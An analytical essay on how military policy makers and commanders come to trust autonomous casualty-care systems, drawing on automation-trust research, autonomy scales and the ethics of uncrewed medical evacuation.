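# Trust in automation among military policy makers and commanders, and the approval of autonomous casualty care

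## Casualty care, autonomous systems and the people who must approve them

Autonomous casualty care is the use of machines to carry, assess or treat wounded soldiers without a person directing every step. *The Ethics of Robotic, Autonomous, and Unmanned Systems Technologies in Life-Saving Roles* (Ramiccio, 2017) reports nine years of work by the US Army's medical department on robots and uncrewed aircraft for moving the wounded. Ukrainian forces are now trying such machines in war.

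An autonomous casualty-care system must be approved at two points before it can reach a wounded soldier. A policy maker, either an official or a senior officer, decides whether the armed forces may acquire and use that type of system, and under what rules. A commander then decides whether to send it in a given situation. Both decisions rest partly on trust, a willingness to rely on a machine when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Researchers have seldom asked policy makers or commanders directly about casualty-care machines. Most of the evidence on officers' trust comes from research on weapons and aircraft and from studies of cadets, so any application to casualty care is an inference.

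### From the point of injury to the operating table

Suppose that fragments from a drone's bomb hit a soldier in the thigh and open an artery. The soldier or whoever is nearest gives the first care, usually a tourniquet, and then a medic takes over. If several people are wounded, the medic has to triage them, which means sorting them by how urgently they need care and how likely they are to benefit from it. NATO forces use four categories. "Immediate" is for people who, like this soldier, will die without quick treatment and will probably live with it. "Delayed" is for people with serious wounds that can wait some hours, and "minimal" is for those who can largely look after themselves. "Expectant" is for people so badly hurt that treating them would use up time and blood that could save others. Triage is a serious decision because a medic who classifies someone as expectant passes over a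 person who is still alive.

The military has two terms for moving a wounded soldier, which outsiders tend to confuse. Medical evacuation (MEDEVAC) uses designated vehicles or aircraft with medical attendants who give care on the way. Casualty evacuation (CASEVAC) uses whatever is available, such as a supply truck or a cargo helicopter, without dedicated medical staff or equipment. The distinction determines who is in charge, because CASEVAC vehicles belong to ground commanders, as Ramiccio points out, and not to the medical evacuation community. An uncrewed vehicle carrying only the patient has no attendant, so it counts as CASEVAC under the current definitions. A vehicle full of automatic treatment devices would be harder to classify, since it would give care on the way without an attendant.

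NATO armies divide casualty care into numbered levels called "roles", which become more capable the further back the soldier travels. Role 1 is the medic and the unit's aid station. Role 2 adds resuscitation with blood and, if a surgical team is present, short operations to stop bleeding. Role 3 is a full hospital in the theatre of war, and Role 4 is a permanent hospital outside it, such as the American one at Landstuhl in Germany. For the thigh wound, the time it takes to reach the first surgeon matters most.

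The well-known target for that interval is the "golden hour," within which a badly wounded soldier should reach a surgical facility. The phrase comes from civilian trauma medicine. It became a firm American rule in Afghanistan in 2009, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered helicopters to deliver critically injured troops to care within 60 minutes. *The Effect of a Golden Hour Policy on the Morbidity and Mortality of Combat Casualties* (Kotwal et al., 2016) compared casualties before and after the order. Median transport time fell from 90 minutes to 43, and the share of casualties who died before reaching a hospital fell from 16% to about 10%. Other parts of battlefield care improved over the same years, so the order does not explain the whole decline in deaths, but one official's decision still changed the odds for thousands of people.

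### Why crewed rescue has become slow or deadly

Helicopters in Afghanistan could get casualties to care within an hour because the enemy had few means of shooting them down and a surgeon was seldom far away. Drones have removed the first of these conditions. In March, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted Senator Jack Reed as saying that drones cause more than half of battlefield casualties in Ukraine. The figure comes from a politician and has no stated method, but military doctors describe the same trend. In Health.mil's *Beyond the battlefield* (2025), the Army surgeon John Holcomb spoke of millions of drones in production and thousands already flying.

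A drone can watch the ground around a casualty and strike anyone who comes to help. International law protects medical personnel, but Cannon (2026) wrote in *Modern Combat Requires Warrior Medics Modeled After Machaon* that scores of them have died on Ukraine's battlefields. Sending an uncrewed vehicle keeps rescuers out of danger but does not by itself make the journey safer for the patient.

The second condition fails over long distances. An American war in the Pacific would put wounded soldiers on islands and ships many hours from a surgeon. *How US Army combat medics are preparing for an Indo-Pacific fight* (Stassis, 2026) adds further obstacles: contested airspace, broken communications, weather and a shortage of evacuation aircraft. *Bridging Sky and Sea*, an article from the US Army War College, describes the same problems of distance, transport and enemy threat in the Pacific campaign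 of the Second World War, when American forces learned to coordinate evacuation by air and sea.

The Army's medical command for the region has responded by redefining the golden hour. *Blood supplies, autonomous systems shape US Army's Indo-Pacific combat care plans* (Stassis, 2026) reports that its commander, Major General E. Darrin Cox, said getting a casualty to a facility within 60 minutes may not be possible there. The command now uses the term for bringing advanced care to the patient before the body's response to injury gets out of control. A sceptic could say that the command has abandoned the 60-minute goal while keeping its name. Either way, the change shifts demand from fast vehicles towards machines that can monitor and treat casualties while they wait.

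The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested the existing arrangements. *Operation Epic Fury* (Department of War Office of Inspector General, 2026), an oversight report to Congress on the American campaign released on 14 September, lists seven service members killed in action, seven killed in non-hostile events and 417 wounded up to 30 June. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had dispersed the more than 50,000 deployed service members, often to new bases, to make them harder to hit. *Iran strikes exposed gaps in medical evacuation ops across Middle East* (Tucker, 2026), published a day after the report, based its headline conclusion on it and described a military still scrambling to meet a rise in casualties that medical professionals had long expected drones to cause. According to *Military doctors' report reveals details on Iran war casualties* (Nieberg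 and Slayton, 2026), the inspector general also drew attention to the plan's dependence on local hospitals, where the military had meant to treat most casualties until it could fly them out of the region.

Nieberg and Slayton were reporting on an article by military doctors that helps explain the gaps. American forces entered the war with medical plans that were adapted from the campaign against Islamic State and assumed few wounded. The casualties came from more than ten countries, and surgery near the front was harder to provide because medical teams were scattered. Dispersal protects troops from missiles, but it can leave the wounded further from a surgeon.

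The worst single case was a drone strike on 1 March at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, which killed six Army Reserve soldiers. Medics treated the wounded at the scene, but damage from the attack delayed taking them to local hospitals. The War Horse reported that the site had no evacuation plan.

This evidence supports autonomous rescue less strongly than it may seem to. An autonomous ambulance would not have given Port Shuaiba a plan, and it would also have needed a route through the damage. The medical load was also fairly light, since most of the wounded needed minimal treatment and 90% of troops returned to duty. It is still worrying that gaps opened with a few hundred wounded, because military planners expect a large war to produce thousands in its first days.

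### The machines, and how much they decide

Three kinds of system could take over part of this work. The first is vehicles that carry casualties. Ramiccio describes the US Navy's experimental cargo aircraft system AACUS, which avoids obstacles and selects its own landing zone under the supervision of an operator who needs no special training. Its developers intended it first for resupply and later for casualties. The second is sensors and software that triage casualties by reading vital signs, from a distance or from a device on the body, and proposing who needs help first. The third is devices that treat casualties. The Navy's research office has worked on one that fits under a stretcher and provides ventilation, fluids, drugs and monitoring. It was meant to keep a critically injured patient stable for at least two to six hours, without a skilled caregiver if necessary.

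Ramiccio imagines putting an autonomous treatment unit inside an uncrewed submarine. The casualty would be alone under the sea for hours while a machine controlled the drugs.

People often use "robot" for remote-controlled, automated and autonomous systems alike, but the differences matter a great deal to anyone asked to approve one. Under remote control, a person makes every choice and the machine carries it out at a distance, as when a surgeon moves each instrument of the da Vinci surgical robot from a console. An automated machine performs a set task by set rules, as when a ventilator delivers a fixed number of breaths a minute. An autonomous system chooses among courses of action itself, within limits that people set. The borders are blurry, and a pump that adjusts a drug dose to the patient's blood pressure could count as either automated or autonomous. Remote control stops working when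 the enemy jams the radio link, a weakness the other two need not share, and much of the pressure towards autonomy comes from this.

Engineers usually describe the steps in between with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases a later, more familiar wording and applies it to an invented case of a rescue aircraft that needs somewhere to land.

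| Level | Division of work | The landing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine gives no help; the person decides and acts | A pilot studies the camera picture and lands by remote control |
| 2 | The machine offers every option | The screen shows all clearings within reach |
| 3 | The machine narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | The machine suggests one option | The screen marks one clearing |
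| 5 | The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The aircraft lands after the operator accepts |
| 6 | The machine acts unless the person vetoes in a limited time | The aircraft lands in ten seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | The machine acts, then always informs the person | The aircraft lands and reports where |
| 8 | The machine acts and informs the person only on request | The operator has to ask where it landed |
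| 9 | The machine acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | The aircraft reports only landings that its software rates as unusual |
| 10 | The machine decides and acts without regard to the person | The aircraft lands and accepts no instruction |

Military writers tend to use three broader categories. A human is "in the loop" when nothing happens until that person acts or confirms (levels 1 to 5), "on the loop" when they watch a machine that acts on its own, and can step in (roughly levels 6 and 7), and "off the loop" when nobody can intervene. Delegation, meaning handing over a decision so that no person confirms each choice, begins at level 6. An operator with ten seconds to object and four other aircraft to watch is nominally on the loop but may be unable to intervene.

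Rating a whole machine with a single number can mislead. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. A triage drone might collect breathing rates with no human involvement but only suggest a category to a medic. The level also doesn't measure how well a system performs. A level 4 system has a low degree of autonomy whether it suggests the right clearing every time or only half the time.

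### Who decides, and for whom

Many people influence whether a commander can send any of these machines. Requirement writers, the staff who specify what a new system must do, decide early whether the specification includes carrying casualties. Medical authorities judge whether the system is fit for patients, and testers measure whether it works. Policy makers permit or forbid its use under rules on weapons and medical devices that were mostly written for other machines. The decision then passes to commanders, to the operators who steer or supervise the machine, and to medics, who load the patient and can accept or override the software's proposals.

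Ramiccio argues that policy makers, requirement writers and medical administrators in particular need to revise old policies to keep up with the technology. Ramiccio assumes that the machines have already passed every engineering requirement and test. That is a fair way to isolate the ethical question, but it takes for granted much of what a cautious official would want to know. Official documents of the time were well ahead of any approval. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff published a concept for robotic systems in use by 2035 that included evacuation, care during transport and even life-saving surgery, but the Army medical department's policy on the subject was still an unapproved draft in 2017.

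The split between CASEVAC and MEDEVAC leaves a gap in this chain. A medical authority would expect to examine a robotic ambulance, but a commander with a dying soldier and no other vehicle could immediately use a cargo robot the unit already had, without that review. In 2012, a NATO research group that included Ramiccio drew up safety standards for uncrewed cargo aircraft because it expected that someone would eventually use them to carry the wounded.

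Casualties have the least say in whether an autonomous system is used on them. They may be unconscious, in shock or heavily medicated, and soldiers are under orders in any case. They are also the ones harmed if the vehicle tips over or the pump gives the wrong dose. People who approve the system accept a risk on the casualty's behalf, and so do people who refuse it and leave the casualty waiting.

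Policy makers and commanders also make different judgements when they decide whether to trust an autonomous system. A policy maker usually judges a class of systems once, over months, and can consult test results, lawyers and doctors. The policy maker must decide whether the systems will do better than the alternatives over many missions, most of which nobody can foresee. A commander may have only five minutes to decide whether to use one particular vehicle, given its history of breakdowns and the current weather and jamming. The commander could instead send four people and an armoured vehicle, or wait for dark. A commander can therefore distrust a machine that a ministry was right to approve, and not use it. Officers who say in a survey that such systems are acceptable are answering something close to the policy maker's question, so their answers don't show whether they would use a particular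 vehicle to evacuate a particular casualty.

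## What trust in automation means

Trust is the willingness to rely on a machine, while reliance is what the person then does with it, whether following it, overriding it or not using it. In war, the two often do not match. A commander whose only remaining vehicle is uncrewed may send it for a casualty while half expecting it to tip over, and a medic who thinks highly of a triage aid may have no time to switch it on. Trustworthiness is how well the machine performs the task under the conditions of use, whatever anyone believes about it.

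### From colleagues to machines

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control that party. They thought three qualities in the other party explain most of this willingness. Ability is competence in a particular field, so an employee may trust a colleague with the accounts but not with an important customer. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person doing the trusting, and integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. People also differ in how readily they trust someone they know nothing about.

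Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no sensible employee trusts that boss with bad news. People also cooperate without trust when they have no alternative. If a wounded soldier lies down on an uncrewed evacuation vehicle's stretcher under orders, with no other way out, or a commander sends the only vehicle available, that shows very little about whether either of them trusts it. Counting completed missions therefore measures reliance rather than trust.

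Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied these ideas to machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguished this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. Workload, lack of time, or an operator's belief that they can do the job better by hand can keep trust from leading to reliance. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that automation researchers generally prefer the word "attitude", while researchers on human relationships prefer "willingness". "Willingness" is more useful for approval decisions, because an official can view rescue robots favourably and still be unwilling to approve one.

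Lee and See also adapted the three qualities, naming performance, process and purpose as the grounds on which people trust a machine. These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, though purpose matches benevolence only loosely, since a machine can't wish anybody well. For a triage aid, performance is how often it has put casualties in the right category. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. An aid that judged blood loss from heart rate alone could mislead a medic about a soldier whose heart was racing from fear. Purpose is why its developers built it and whether people are now using it for that.

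Trust that rests on only one of these grounds is fragile, according to Lee and See. A commander who knows only that an evacuation robot's last ten runs succeeded has little reason to keep trusting it when the eleventh fails. A commander who also knows that the robot loses its way in smoke can stop using it in those conditions.

A later model, which Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir developed from a 2015 survey of the research, divides trust into three layers by origin. Dispositional trust comes from a person's culture, age, personality and professional training. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload and danger, and with the person's expertise and mood. Learned trust begins with the machine's reputation and changes with experience of it, including when and how it makes mistakes. The Norwegian defence researcher Michael Mayer applied these layers to military systems in *Trusting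 machine intelligence* (2023).

People disposed to trust automation are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%.

If the three layers also apply to approval, a policy maker who has never watched a rescue robot at work lacks the learned trust of an operator who has run one forty times, and must depend mostly on disposition and reputation. This is an inference, because Hoff and Bashir drew on experiments with people who operated automated systems, not officials who approve them. Michael Mayer warns that people often expect a machine to work perfectly at first, and when it errs they go straight from too much trust to too little. If officers react the same way, a flawless demonstration could prepare them poorly for the first failure in the field.

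The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, gave a much less detailed definition of trust in its 2016 study of autonomy. As Ramiccio quotes it, commanders must have "a confidence that the autonomous functions will operate as intended." This definition is useful because it mentions commanders, whom academic definitions leave out, and describes something testers can check.

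The Board's definition also leaves a good deal out. A cargo aircraft that banks steeply to avoid ground fire is operating as intended, but its designers may not have intended it to carry a patient with a broken spine. Lee and See's "purpose" covers that problem, but the Board's wording covers it only if somebody asks whose intention counts. The definition also doesn't require the confidence to be deserved, so a commander with great faith in a bad machine would satisfy it. Mayer and colleagues, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, would not call every such confidence trust, because in their usage a person who trusts has recognised a risk and accepted it. A commander who has weighed the robot against a four-person rescue team trusts it in this sense, but one who has never considered that the radio link might fail is only confident.

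### Calibration, and knowing when to overrule

In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined the terms researchers use for poor reliance on automation. They distinguished use, which is choosing to switch automation on or off, from misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when that reliance isn't warranted. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automatic navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also defined abuse, in which designers or managers automate a job without regard for the people left to run it.

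Disuse occurs in organisations as well. Balis and O'Neill (2022) recount in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, that NASA under-used the autonomy of its early Mars rovers because it feared the consequences of a failure. Large teams of engineers micromanaged the rovers instead. The mistake was understandable, because NASA could not replace a rover lost on Mars.

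Li and colleagues classify the newer terms "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" as forms of misuse and disuse, respectively. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative.

Nearly everyone recommends calibrated trust as the remedy, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the machine really is. Lee and See add two refinements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. An officer who rates both a robot that finishes half its runs and one that finishes nine in ten as "pretty good" has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function or to current conditions, rather than to the machine as a whole. A medic might rightly trust an aid's breath count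 but distrust its estimate of blood loss, or trust both in dry weather but not in rain.

An example shows why the refinements matter. Suppose that a triage aid sorts 90 of 100 casualties correctly and a medic working alone sorts 80 correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the medic is just as likely to missort a casualty whether or not the aid does. The 100 casualties then divide as follows.

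| | Medic right | Medic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 72 | 18 |
| Aid wrong | 8 | 2 |

A medic who always follows the aid sorts 90 casualties correctly, and one who never follows it sorts 80 correctly. A medic who always knew which was right when they disagreed would sort 98 correctly, missing only the two casualties that both the medic and the aid got wrong.

A medic whose trust is calibrated only to the aid's average accuracy can sort at most 90 of 100 casualties correctly. If all the medic knows is that the aid is right nine times in ten, the best policy is to follow it every time. Following it in only a random share of cases gives worse results. Apart from the two casualties whom both misjudge, the medic and the aid disagree on 26, and the aid is right about 18 of them, or 69%. A medic who sided with the aid in a random 69% of those disagreements would rely on it exactly as often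 as it is right, but would sort only about 87 casualties correctly, three fewer than by always following it.

To get more than 90 casualties right, the medic has to overrule the aid in some cases. Each override adds one to the total if the medic is right and subtracts one if the aid is right, so more than half of the overrides must be correct. If the medic chose them at random, only 31% would be. The medic therefore needs some sign that the aid is likely to be wrong, such as a slipped sensor or a painkiller that has slowed the casualty's breathing.

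The sign can be crude. Suppose mud covers the sensor on 20 of the 100 casualties, and the aid is right about 14 of those and 76 of the other 80, while the medic is right 80% of the time in both groups. A medic who follows the aid except when there is mud on the sensor will be right about 92 casualties (76 plus 16). Specificity of this kind requires no insight into individual cases.

The figure of 98 depends heavily on the assumption of independent errors. If all ten of the aid's mistakes fell among the medic's twenty, because both missed the same concealed bleeding, even perfect discernment could not raise the figure above 90. Software trained on medics' past decisions might well make many of the same mistakes. The calculation also counts all errors equally, though telling a soldier with internal bleeding to wait is far worse than rushing one with a sprained ankle to the surgeon.

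The same table shows why a count of automation bias errors means little unless we know how good the aid is. A medic who always follows the aid makes eight errors that an unaided medic would have avoided. All eight fit the definition of automation bias, but this medic still does better than one who works alone. Refusing the aid avoids those eight errors but causes eighteen others, through algorithm aversion. A conference paper, *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, uses "automation bias" more narrowly, to mean deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. That definition seems fairer, because it doesn't count a medic as biased for missing evidence that wasn't there.

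Policy makers and commanders need different parts of this information. An official deciding whether medics may have the aid can rely largely on the comparison of 90 against 80, provided that testers obtained both figures under realistic conditions. The commander and the medic benefit from knowing when the aid fails. The official can help them know this by refusing to approve an aid that doesn't indicate when a sensor reading is bad.

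### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some people think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines. The most cited definition of trust, by Mayer and colleagues, applies only to a party that seems to act "with volition". A triage aid has no volition, so the definition, read strictly, rules out trusting an aid or a robot.

Ramiccio reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that technology is a neutral tool, so we should neither trust nor distrust it, and trust belongs to the people who use it. Ramiccio takes this from the political theorist Langdon Winner, quoting a passage in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) in which the tool is "completely neutral" and whether it does good or harm depends on how it is used.

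Winner is an odd authority for this view, as one of its best-known critics. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argues that the design of a bridge or a machine can itself determine who has power over whom. The 1977 passage is best read as Winner's account of the conventional wisdom, which Winner later questions in the book.

The argument does not depend on Winner, and it has some merit because it keeps the blame with people who can answer for what happens. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Balis and O'Neill cite, goes further, arguing that nobody needs to trust AI. In her view, engineers can build it for accountability, and we can hold people responsible when it fails.

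But a commander can't question the developers during an operation, and still has to judge whether this vehicle will get across this field, even if everyone agrees to use the word "trust" only of people. Ramiccio runs into the same difficulty a few pages later. The chapter ends with a sensible definition of trust in autonomous systems that covers the machine as well as its users: confidence that the machine will perform to specification, and that people will employ it within the law, the rules of engagement and policy.

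Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies those of its designers. They also describe an experiment which suggests that trust in machines is real but works a little differently from trust in people. Participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump to an automatic controller. In one condition they knew it was a machine, and in the other they believed it was a fellow operator. Trust predicted handing over the pump more strongly when they knew it was a machine. With the supposed colleague, their decision also depended on how they thought others saw them. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but bear it alone with a machine. If commanders feel the same way, some of their reluctance to send a robot will be unrelated to how well it drives.

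Balis and O'Neill define trust modestly, as positive expectations of what the system will do, with no assumption about its motives. This definition seems adequate for a stretcher robot on a known route, but less clearly so for a machine that ranks patients.

Heather Roff and David Danks, writing about autonomous weapons, distinguished two standards of trust. If the system is a tool, reliable and predictable behaviour is enough. If it is more like a moral agent, with values and preferences, the threshold is much higher. Michael Mayer reports that Roff and Danks were uneasy about classifying every system as one or the other, but he finds the distinction helpful. An autonomous system exercises something like judgement, and its behaviour stops being predictable in situations that nobody tested.

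Triage software has this problem even if nobody believes it has values of its own. Somebody must decide whether it should aim to save the most lives or return the most soldiers to the fight. Two versions could score the same on ordinary casualties and still give the last unit of blood to different soldiers. The values are those of the developers and the medical authorities, so a policy maker can demand to see them written down. That may not be enough for systems that learn from data. Balis and O'Neill warn that an explanation produced for such a system is "a story about a decision", which can be convincing without being true.

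*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) makes a different objection, which concerns the institutions that use the language of trust. It examines American, British and Australian defence documents and argues that this language serves to get military robots and AI adopted, while pushing aside the political questions of whom armed forces will use them against and why. The Australian navy's strategy, for example, announced that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as though the trust were certain to follow. A British document aimed to ensure that questions of ethics and trust "do not impede" legitimate development. The Defense Science Board, in the same study that told commanders they must have confidence, called trust core to the Pentagon's success in "broader adoption of autonomy".

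The article, by its own account, has not shown any effect of this language on policy or practice. But much of the research does seem to be done with adoption in mind. Li and colleagues, for example, say they hope work on trust will increase public acceptance of AI.

A defender can answer that calibrated trust can justify refusing a machine as readily as buying one. Lee and See treat too much trust as just as serious a failing as too little. A ministry's motives also don't affect how often a robot reaches the aid station. The question of "against whom" matters less for a rescue vehicle than for a weapon, but it still applies, because the same vehicle may carry ammunition on the way out, and someone decides whether enemy wounded may ride back on it. The critique is most useful for reading official papers. When one of them describes a system as "trusted", an official can reasonably ask who trusts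 it, for which task and on what record.

### Why one group's trust does not carry over

Balis and O'Neill start from the premise that military AI needs trust at every level, from operators and commanders to political leaders and the public. Their paper builds on earlier work by the defence company QinetiQ, and they clearly want adoption to succeed. Still, the premise fits casualty care because any of these four groups can stop a rescue robot. A public scandal can end the programme, a minister can withhold permission, a commander can decline to deploy the robot, and an operator can take over the controls at the first sign of trouble.

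These groups also trust different things. *Trusting technology to wage war* cites a British Army paper in which soldiers have to trust the machines, military regulators have to trust the soldiers, and society has to trust the regulators. Of the three, only the soldiers have to trust a machine. A rescue robot raises questions beyond the policy maker's about many missions and the commander's about a single one. The operator wants to know whether it will keep going when the radio link drops. A minister has to be able to defend the decision after the first death, and the public may wonder whether the army is leaving its wounded to machines. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

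People sometimes trust a system because they trust somebody who built it or knows it, which Balis and O'Neill call transitive trust. They say that British defence's current decision aids benefit from this because the algorithms are fairly simple and the few users either helped to develop them or know those who did. This trust weakens as a system spreads to people who have never met its makers.

Trust also matters for automation that doesn't use AI. When the French Army introduced machines for packing parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed, which helped restore their confidence.

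One safe jump by a supervisor is almost worthless as evidence that the parachutes are reliable. If one parachute in a hundred were faulty, the supervisor would still land safely 99 times out of 100. But a rule that requires supervisors to jump makes them share the danger, which gives them a strong reason to check the parachutes carefully. This may make the parachutes better as well as more trusted. A rescue robot's developer could also ride on its stretcher, and soldiers might well think better of the robot afterwards. But the ride would show little about how safe the robot is for a sedated patient with a chest wound, who can't hold on or shout as a healthy developer can.

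Balis and O'Neill also divide trust by what people must trust. They list five "trust points": the decision to use AI for this purpose, the data that goes in, how the system processes it, the output, and the surrounding organisation. They describe these as multiplicative, so that no trust at one point means no trust overall. They offer no scale, and it would be unwise to take the multiplication literally, since 90% trust at each point would give only 59% overall. But the underlying idea is sound enough. A commander who trusts a robot's navigation, for example, will still not send it if nobody at the destination has orders to meet it.

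Approval from superiors has some influence on whether subordinates trust a robot. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the profession's education and regulation. An official certificate could create trust in a robot in the same way. Lee and See also warn that trust based on a category or a rule is fragile when conditions are no longer normal. A certificate is evidence of how the robot performed under test conditions, which may differ from the conditions an enemy creates in combat.

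Armed forces have few chances to replace trust based on a system's reputation with trust learned from experience. A bank's trading software produces results all day, but armies, as Balis and O'Neill observe, meet their adversaries only occasionally, and exercises only approximate combat. Roff and Danks proposed giving each unit a liaison officer who would work closely with the autonomous system and share their understanding of it with the others. Michael Mayer thinks the idea has promise but also limits. The liaison officer may be killed or posted elsewhere, and the rest of the unit must then rely on the system's reputation again.

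Michael Mayer expects that well-calibrated trust may not transfer between people of different cultural backgrounds, so one member of a coalition could be comfortable with a system while another is not. If soldiers from two allied armies lay wounded side by side, a robot might be available to carry one but have to wait for a second commander's permission to carry the other.

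## The moral case for uncrewed rescue and the objections to it

In 2006, 2009 and 2013, the US Army's medical department issued memoranda against evacuating wounded soldiers on uncrewed vehicles without a medic, though it did allow a machine to carry a casualty a short distance out of danger. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, criticized the policy in *Left Behind* (War on the Rocks, 2014). He doubted that the memoranda bound anyone, because the department had called its policy a "position paper" and ground commanders are responsible for casualty evacuation (CASEVAC). But the Pentagon's plan for uncrewed systems also stated that policy prohibited such evacuation, and Scharre feared that nobody would pay to adapt a cargo helicopter for a forbidden purpose.

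Ramiccio wrote the 2017 paper, for an ethics certificate at the Naval War College, to give leaders in military medicine the confidence to approve these machines. He argues that in extreme circumstances those leaders have a "fundamental moral obligation" to use them. The U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *USAARL Hosts International Meeting*, a notice about a NATO working group's meeting in January 2011, lists him as a member of the group and as head of flight systems at the Army's aeromedical laboratory. He therefore knew the machines well, and had also put years of work into them.

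### When a machine should go

Ramiccio confines the argument to "D4" scenarios, which are denied, dirty, dangerous or disastrous. In a denied scenario, ordinary help can't get through, as when troops trapped in a city battle need blood that the usual supply vehicles can't deliver. His dangerous cases include a ground robot fetching a soldier under heavy fire and an uncrewed boat searching for a lost sailor on a stormy night. A radioactive "dirty bomb" that wounds hundreds of people in a city is both dirty and disastrous. Most of the ground near a front line patrolled by drones is now dangerous, so the restriction excludes less than it did in 2017.

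In *Flying Dirty* (2022), Hicks, a Navy bomb-disposal officer, and Stoodley, an Air Force aviator, argue that uncrewed aircraft should carry casualties out of contaminated areas and hand them over to crewed aircraft. A helicopter that collects casualties after a chemical attack becomes contaminated, and cleaning cannot remove all the danger to later crews. The crew must also fly in protective gear that limits their sight, dexterity and endurance. Hicks and Stoodley cite a projected cost of about $700 per flying hour for electric air taxis, against roughly $5,000 for an Army Black Hawk helicopter, but they consider sparing crews these dangers more important than saving money.

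Ramiccio's argument rests on three principles. "Unnecessary risk" allows a commander to send a machine if a human rescue would put the rescuers in grave danger. "Necessity" allows it when the casualty has no other hope of recovery, and "immediacy" allows it when no ordinary vehicle is available and time is short. The last two overlap almost entirely, and both describe real situations. Small Wars Journal reports, for example, that ground robots in Ukraine brought out three wounded soldiers who had been stranded near the front for more than a month.

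The principle of unnecessary risk matters most for approval, because it is the only one that applies when a crew could go. Ramiccio cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who argued in 2010 that armed forces have a duty to use uninhabited aircraft. But the comparison with ordinary drones is imperfect. A pilot can do much the same job from a ground station, so protecting the pilot need not harm anyone else much, but a medic who stays behind can't keep pressure on a wound. An uncrewed rescue may therefore protect the crew partly by putting the casualty at greater risk. If so, somebody has to decide how much extra risk to the casualty is acceptable.

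Ramiccio adds supporting ideas of proportionality, justice, beneficence (actively doing good to the patient) and rights. He admits that opponents of uncrewed evacuation often cite some of these against it, but he reinterprets them in its favour. His boldest claim is that wounded soldiers have a right to recovery by machine, especially when no other option exists. If they do, an official who refuses to approve a machine violates that right. He derives the right from the World Health Organization's language about human dignity, which seems too general to support it, since a patient could equally appeal to dignity to refuse evacuation by machine.

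Ramiccio's argument does not address consent. He takes his definition of justice from the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of ethics for research on human subjects. Of the report's three principles, the one he leaves out, respect for persons, is the basis for informed consent. A casualty in shock cannot consent to being carried by a new kind of machine, but an armed force could ask soldiers before they deploy whether they would accept an uncrewed evacuation if no medic could reach them. Soldiers may feel pressure to agree, so their answers would not settle the matter, but officials would at least know what the people at risk think.

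For the decision itself, Ramiccio offers six questions, each beginning with A. The right-hand column below is an inference about who could answer them.

| Question | What Ramiccio asks | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Application | What is the machine for, and does the crisis warrant it? | The policy maker for permitted uses, the commander for the crisis |
| Accountability | Who owns it, controls it and decides to send it? | The policy maker, in advance |
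| Alternatives | Are ordinary rescue vehicles available? If not, which machines are? | The commander |
| Achievability | Can it do its job in these conditions, and has anyone used it this way before? | Testers, then the commander |
| Autonomy level | Which mode has the least risk and the best chance of success? | The policy maker sets limits and the commander chooses within them |
| Assessment of risk | What metric measures the risk, and has the staff examined every way to reduce it? | Nobody, until someone chooses a metric |

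These are sensible questions, but the two hardest remain open. Ramiccio lists candidates for who should be accountable, from the theatre commander down to the unit medic, and says that policy will decide, which is little help to the official who has to write the policy. He also asks for a risk metric without proposing one.

### Cargo drones and motor ambulances

Ramiccio took much of his case study from the NATO group's 2012 report on safe-ride standards. The group expected soldiers to commandeer cargo drones for casualties in a crisis. *Developing TCCC Guidelines for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Casualty Evacuation* (Parker, 2020), an editorial on guidelines for battlefield first aid, quotes the group's view that this would happen as soon as such aircraft reached the battlefield. Designers should therefore make sure a patient could survive a flight in a cargo drone before anyone needs to use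 one that way.

Even an official who opposes uncrewed evacuation can accept this argument and want cargo drones to fly gently enough for a casualty with a spinal injury, in case one ever has to be carried. The argument does require measurements of the conditions on board. AirMed&Rescue describes Army researchers fitting instruments to a DP-14, a small twin-rotor drone, to record the shock, vibration, noise, temperature, pressure, acceleration and pitch that a patient would experience. They had not yet flown a person in it.

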